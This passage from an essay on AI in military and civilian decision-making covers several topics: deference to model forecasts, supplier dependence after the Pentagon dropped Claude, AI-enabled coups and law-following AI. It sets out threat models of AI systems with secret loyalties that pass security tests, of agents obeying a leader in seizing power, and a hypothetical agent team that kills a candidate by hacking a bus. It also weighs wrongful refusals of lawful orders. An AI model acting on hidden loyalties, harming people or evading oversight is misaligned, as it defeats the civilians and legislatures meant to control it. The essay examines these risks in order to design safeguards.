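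Machine advice on war may not deserve that much deference. Echevarria compares it to the statistics that West Point's football team uses when deciding whether to gamble on keeping the ball. But coaches face that choice many times a season and see the result within seconds. Cabinets rarely decide on war, and as Müller and colleagues point out, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a general reports that a model puts the chance of an enemy attack this month at 70%. The minister asks about earlier 70% forecasts and learns that seven out of ten came true. That matches the forecast exactly, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

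The minister also sees only the answer that the staff chose to bring. Without lying, an officer could put the question to the model twenty times in slightly different words and present the answer that supports the plan the staff already favors. Machine analysis is also not always labeled. One American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff must run a piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. If several levels of a headquarters adopt that rule, a model will have influenced a paper many times before a minister reads it as an officer's opinion.

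Whoever chooses a planning staff's software may also be choosing how aggressive its advice will be. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries in simulated crises. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some escalated more than others. Companies have long since replaced those models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

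Echevarria admits that the argument is speculative, and there seems to be no published study of how a real cabinet treats AI analysis. Experiments on automation bias make it plausible that leaders would defer to AI, but the participants were classifying images, including images of aircraft, rather than deciding whether to go to war.

The best reply is that civilians can use AI too. A minister who could never have checked a logistics plan alone can ask a model to list the plan's assumptions, find figures that contradict each other and suggest questions. Churchill knew to ask where the German invasion force in the exercise had got its fuel. A model could suggest that question to someone with no military background, which would narrow a gap in knowledge that has always favored officers. Echevarria and Brooks both expect civilians to seek their own advice from AI. Echevarria worries that civilians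 and officers will then compete to produce better analysis, and that the company whose predictions have the best record will become a third voice alongside them. Ministers could also try different models until they find one that agrees with them.

### Giving civilians an analysis of their own

Presidents used rival experts long before AI. In 1907 Theodore Roosevelt arranged a debate over battleships armed only with big guns. Echevarria credits that debate with ending the dominance of Alfred Thayer Mahan, the country's foremost naval expert. In the 1960s Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had civilian analysts check the services' claims about weapons they wanted. This gave him a real say in choosing weapons, but the same faith in numbers led the Pentagon to measure progress in Vietnam by counting enemy dead.

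A ministry could start with a few technical staff who report to the minister, have access to the data behind any military analysis and are allowed to rerun it. A legislature needs its own technical staff. Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. In 1988 the office warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile defense might well fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war. The computer scientist David Parnas had already resigned from a Pentagon panel over similar doubts. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his argument that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions or know the enemy's decoys beforehand. Parnas was free to resign and publish his objections, which an officer whose next promotion depended on the program could not easily have done.

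A second analysis helps only if it doesn't always make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two models are each wrong in 20% of crises. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 4% of crises. But if both rely on the same false intelligence report, both could be wrong in up to 20%, and their agreement would make the minister more confident. The civilian staff should therefore use a different model and some different sources, and finish its analysis before seeing the military's.

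Each analysis that reaches a cabinet should come with a log of the questions put to the model, every answer, the version used and the data it had, so that the officer's twenty attempts are visible. A copy should go to an office outside the chain of command, such as the cabinet secretariat, so that the staff who wrote the paper cannot alter the log afterward. The minister will never read most of it, but the technical staff can check a sample. It would also help if the general had to name the one fact that would change the recommendation if it proved false.

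Civilians who bring in their own tools need technical support too. Müller and colleagues cite the Signal chat in which senior American officials discussed an attack in Yemen in 2025. An official's phone had stored a journalist's number under the wrong name, so the journalist joined the group and followed the discussion live. The encryption worked, but nobody had checked whether a phone that updates its contacts by itself was fit for war planning. A minister who pastes a secret plan into a public chatbot to get a second opinion would make the same kind of mistake.

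### Dependence on a supplier

In February 2026 the military had only two large generative AI models on its classified networks. Only Claude was near the frontier, and replacing it would take months, according to Defense One (2026). President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, but it was still running in Maven when the war against Iran began a day later.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had worried about this since January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether its model had been used in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) quotes Michael as wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight" and left troops at risk. He took the question to Hegseth, and described the leadership's reaction as a "whoa moment". The concern was fair, whatever one thinks of the designation that followed, because an officer under fire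 has no time to rephrase a request that the model has refused.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) identifies five ways a supplier can shape military choices without giving orders. In the table below, a fictional headquarters uses a commercial language model to help plan searches for launcher trucks.

| What the supplier can do | How it could affect the headquarters | What the ministry can do |
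|---|---|---|
| Build limits into the model | It refuses to plan a strike near a town | Test for refusals before use, and keep a second model ready |
| Change the model | An update alters how it ranks search areas | Keep the approved version until the new one passes the same tests |
| Withdraw it or raise the price | The contract ends in the middle of a campaign | Buy a long notice period and practice switching |
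| Withhold information | Nobody can find out why it left out a likely site | Log every request, answer and version on the ministry's own servers |
| Shape habits | Planners stop asking for options it handles badly | Have some teams plan without it |

All of this can happen without bad intentions. The last effect is the hardest to spot, because no planner will complain that an option is missing if nobody thought of it.

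Wei and Shu propose making models replaceable. Software that the state controls would decide which model gets each task, which version runs and what a person must review. It would also keep the logs, and no model's output could set off an attack by itself. If one supplier withdrew, the headquarters would switch to another or to a simpler fallback under the same rules. Wei and Shu did not build or test such a system.

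The Pentagon's next steps are the closest thing to a test of how dependent it was on Claude. On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, including all work on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported a similar move to several suppliers on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform. Michael now says relying on any single model was a mistake, since the leading one can change from month to month. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, but it was able to end that dependence in about seven months.

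It is harder to tell what the military lost by switching models. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster, but he had made the case against Anthropic in his memorandum, and the Pentagon has published no error rates for comparing the models. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes an expert who expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias at first, because people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The heaviest users had the most to lose, since they had built their own procedures around the old model and knew its weak points.

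Being able to replace a model also leaves other kinds of dependence in place. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT doesn't reduce Maven's reliance on Palantir's software. If a contractor builds the layer that Wei and Shu want the state to control, and only the contractor's engineers understand it, the state's control is mostly formal. A ministry needs enough engineers of its own to change the routing rules and read the logs without the firm's help. Employing them costs money every year, as does testing a second model that may never be needed.

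Twice a year, a headquarters could run an inexpensive drill in which it turns off its main model for a day, works with the substitute and counts the errors. A legislature could ask the ministry to report how long it would take to change the supplier of each critical system.

A government that is free to replace any AI model that refuses a request can also replace one that refuses an unlawful order.

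### When nobody is there to refuse

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders halfheartedly. Civilian control therefore has to mean more than obedience to the civilian at the top, because these soldiers helped keep a president from silencing the legislature by not fully obeying him, even though he was their elected commander.

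Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this safeguard. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them for hacking, persuasion, weapons design and planning until nobody could stop the group.

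*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for systems that are loyal to their user and indifferent to the law. In one of its scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, imitating the coding style of foreign hackers, and steer it off the bridge. A soldier would have had a legal duty to refuse that order and could have gone to prison for obeying it. The threat of prison would not deter an AI agent, and one built only to serve the president would avoid breaking the law only when breaking it might get her into trouble.

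AI can remove people from the chain of command long before robots replace an army. Brooks imagines a carrier group's commander telling a system simply to "protect the carrier", an order that bypasses the officers who now coordinate the defense. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten people, each with a one in ten chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. If software replaces eight of them, the chance falls to 19%. Installing eight copies of a model that sometimes refuses would not bring it back to 65%, because the copies would probably all refuse or all comply. Even if a single refusal doesn't stop a coup, the person who refused can serve as a witness.

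There are good reasons to discount the danger. No one has yet staged a coup with AI, and the argument rests on reasoning about systems more capable than those militaries now use. Human refusal is also an unreliable safeguard. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and few of the men present refused to take part. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* adds that automation rarely just replaces people. It also creates work for those who repair the software, supply the data and adapt both to unexpected conditions, which makes armies' organizations more complicated.

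AI has improved much since that article appeared in 2023, but its point about the people behind the machines still holds, though it is only partly reassuring. Technicians who keep a drone fleet running may not know its orders, so they may be less likely than soldiers outside parliament to realize they are helping a coup. A coup also doesn't require a whole army. Its leaders need to control the capital's communications, a few buildings and the flow of information for perhaps two days, and software could do some of that work well before it could fight a war.

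### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only AI agents that refuse illegal orders, including orders from the people they serve. In similar older proposals, programmers translated a few statutes into code. Current language models can read and reason about the laws directly, so an agent could apply a much wider range of rules, starting with core constitutional and criminal law. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that an agent refuses illegal orders before they give it official power. Testers could give the agent realistic unlawful orders, some with a false legal opinion attached.

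The most serious objection is that a system which refuses orders also weakens civilian control. An elected government's own weapons could refuse its orders on grounds that a company's engineers chose during training. Michael has called it undemocratic for a supplier to limit what the military does. Refusals would also often be wrong. Suppose one order in 10,000 is unlawful and the software wrongly refuses 1% of lawful ones. It would then block about a hundred lawful orders for every unlawful one it caught, and some of those might be requests for help from troops under attack.

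Officers already have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, so holding a machine to the same standard would take no legitimate power from a president. The legislature would also set the limits, instead of a company. Even Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause leaves room for such limits in principle, since it demands only lawful uses. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would obey existing laws on surveillance and democratic processes but would not let suppliers set its rules. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he also accepted that AI should have safeguards against misuse, even by the Pentagon. The remaining disagreement is largely over who decides what is unlawful.

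O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open, and none of the possible answers is satisfactory. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might act on a conclusion no lawyer shares. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent's prediction would also have to ignore any chance of hiding evidence or winning a pardon.

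The executive branch's lawyers normally interpret the law for the government. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that brutal interrogation methods were legal, and the department later withdrew the advice. An AI agent that accepted every such opinion would prevent little illegal conduct. But O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring agents to reject a president's interpretation would intrude on the president's authority. Judges are more independent, but a single judge who could change how every government AI agent interprets the law would become a target for pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of three judges drawn at random from around the country.

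A panel could not rule in time on a launcher that will drive off in half an hour, but it could settle general questions beforehand, such as whether an AI agent may help station troops at polling places. A federal statute already forbids stationing troops there in nearly all circumstances. These limits are a reason to prefer a short list of forbidden acts and have the agent pause in doubtful cases.

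| Order to a military AI system | Suitable response | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a lawful strike that the staff think unwise | Carry it out | Not needed |
| Nominate a building whose file has an unresolved warning | Pause, and send the file to a lawyer and the commander | The commander, by name and in writing |
| Cut off legislators' phones before a vote | Refuse, and alert an office outside the chain of command | Nobody in the chain of command |

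The pause avoids most of the harm from wrong refusals and leaves a named person responsible. It would not stop a commander who is part of the plot, so the clearest cases need an outright refusal.

Even a good list may not last. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that developers can make a model's legal compliance last. Anyone with full access to a model can usually train its refusals away. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. Police routinely follow a single car, for example, but following every car in a capital would be mass surveillance. The paper also notes that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call law-following AI "plausibly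 desirable", which seems about right.

### Dividing control over the machines

A model's behavior in an organization depends partly on its standing instructions, text supplied to the model before any user's request, which can be changed in minutes. In May 2025 the AI company xAI said that somebody had altered the instructions for its Grok chatbot without authorization, after which Grok brought up a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. People noticed within hours because the answers were public. On a classified network, a less obvious change, such as an instruction to leave one general's units out of every alert, might go unnoticed for months.

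A ministry can require two approvals for any change to the system's instructions, one from the command that uses the system and one from an office outside that command, such as the testers. The same rule should cover retraining and changes to the list of people allowed to give the system orders. In an emergency one approval might be enough, but the change should lapse after three days unless the other office agrees. The servers should automatically send a record of each change to an office outside the chain of command, so that hiding a change would require that office's help.

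Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one person can quickly dismiss both officials. The dismissals of senior officers, military lawyers and inspectors general in 2025 show that this is a practical concern. Congress could not give the second approval itself, for much the same constitutional reason that one of its committees cannot approve each drone. But it could require by law that GAO or the intelligence committees receive the record, and that the executive tell them when it replaces a model that refused an order.

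Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one model with a secret loyalty could not control everything. That risk is a better reason for the Pentagon's new approach than any Michael has given. Using several suppliers works only if every supplier's model has to pass the same tests for refusing unlawful orders, because otherwise a leader could give the order to whichever model obeys.

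O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on whether governments should keep AI agents out of some jobs entirely. They point out that the agents could improve public services and that rival states may adopt them anyway. Those are fair reasons to accept agents in logistics or air defense, but weak ones where domestic power is at stake. A legislature could reserve certain posts for people by law, including the guards at parliament, the units that can make arrests and the staff who run the capital's emergency communications. The military would lose little efficiency, and an unlawful order would still have to go through people who could refuse it.
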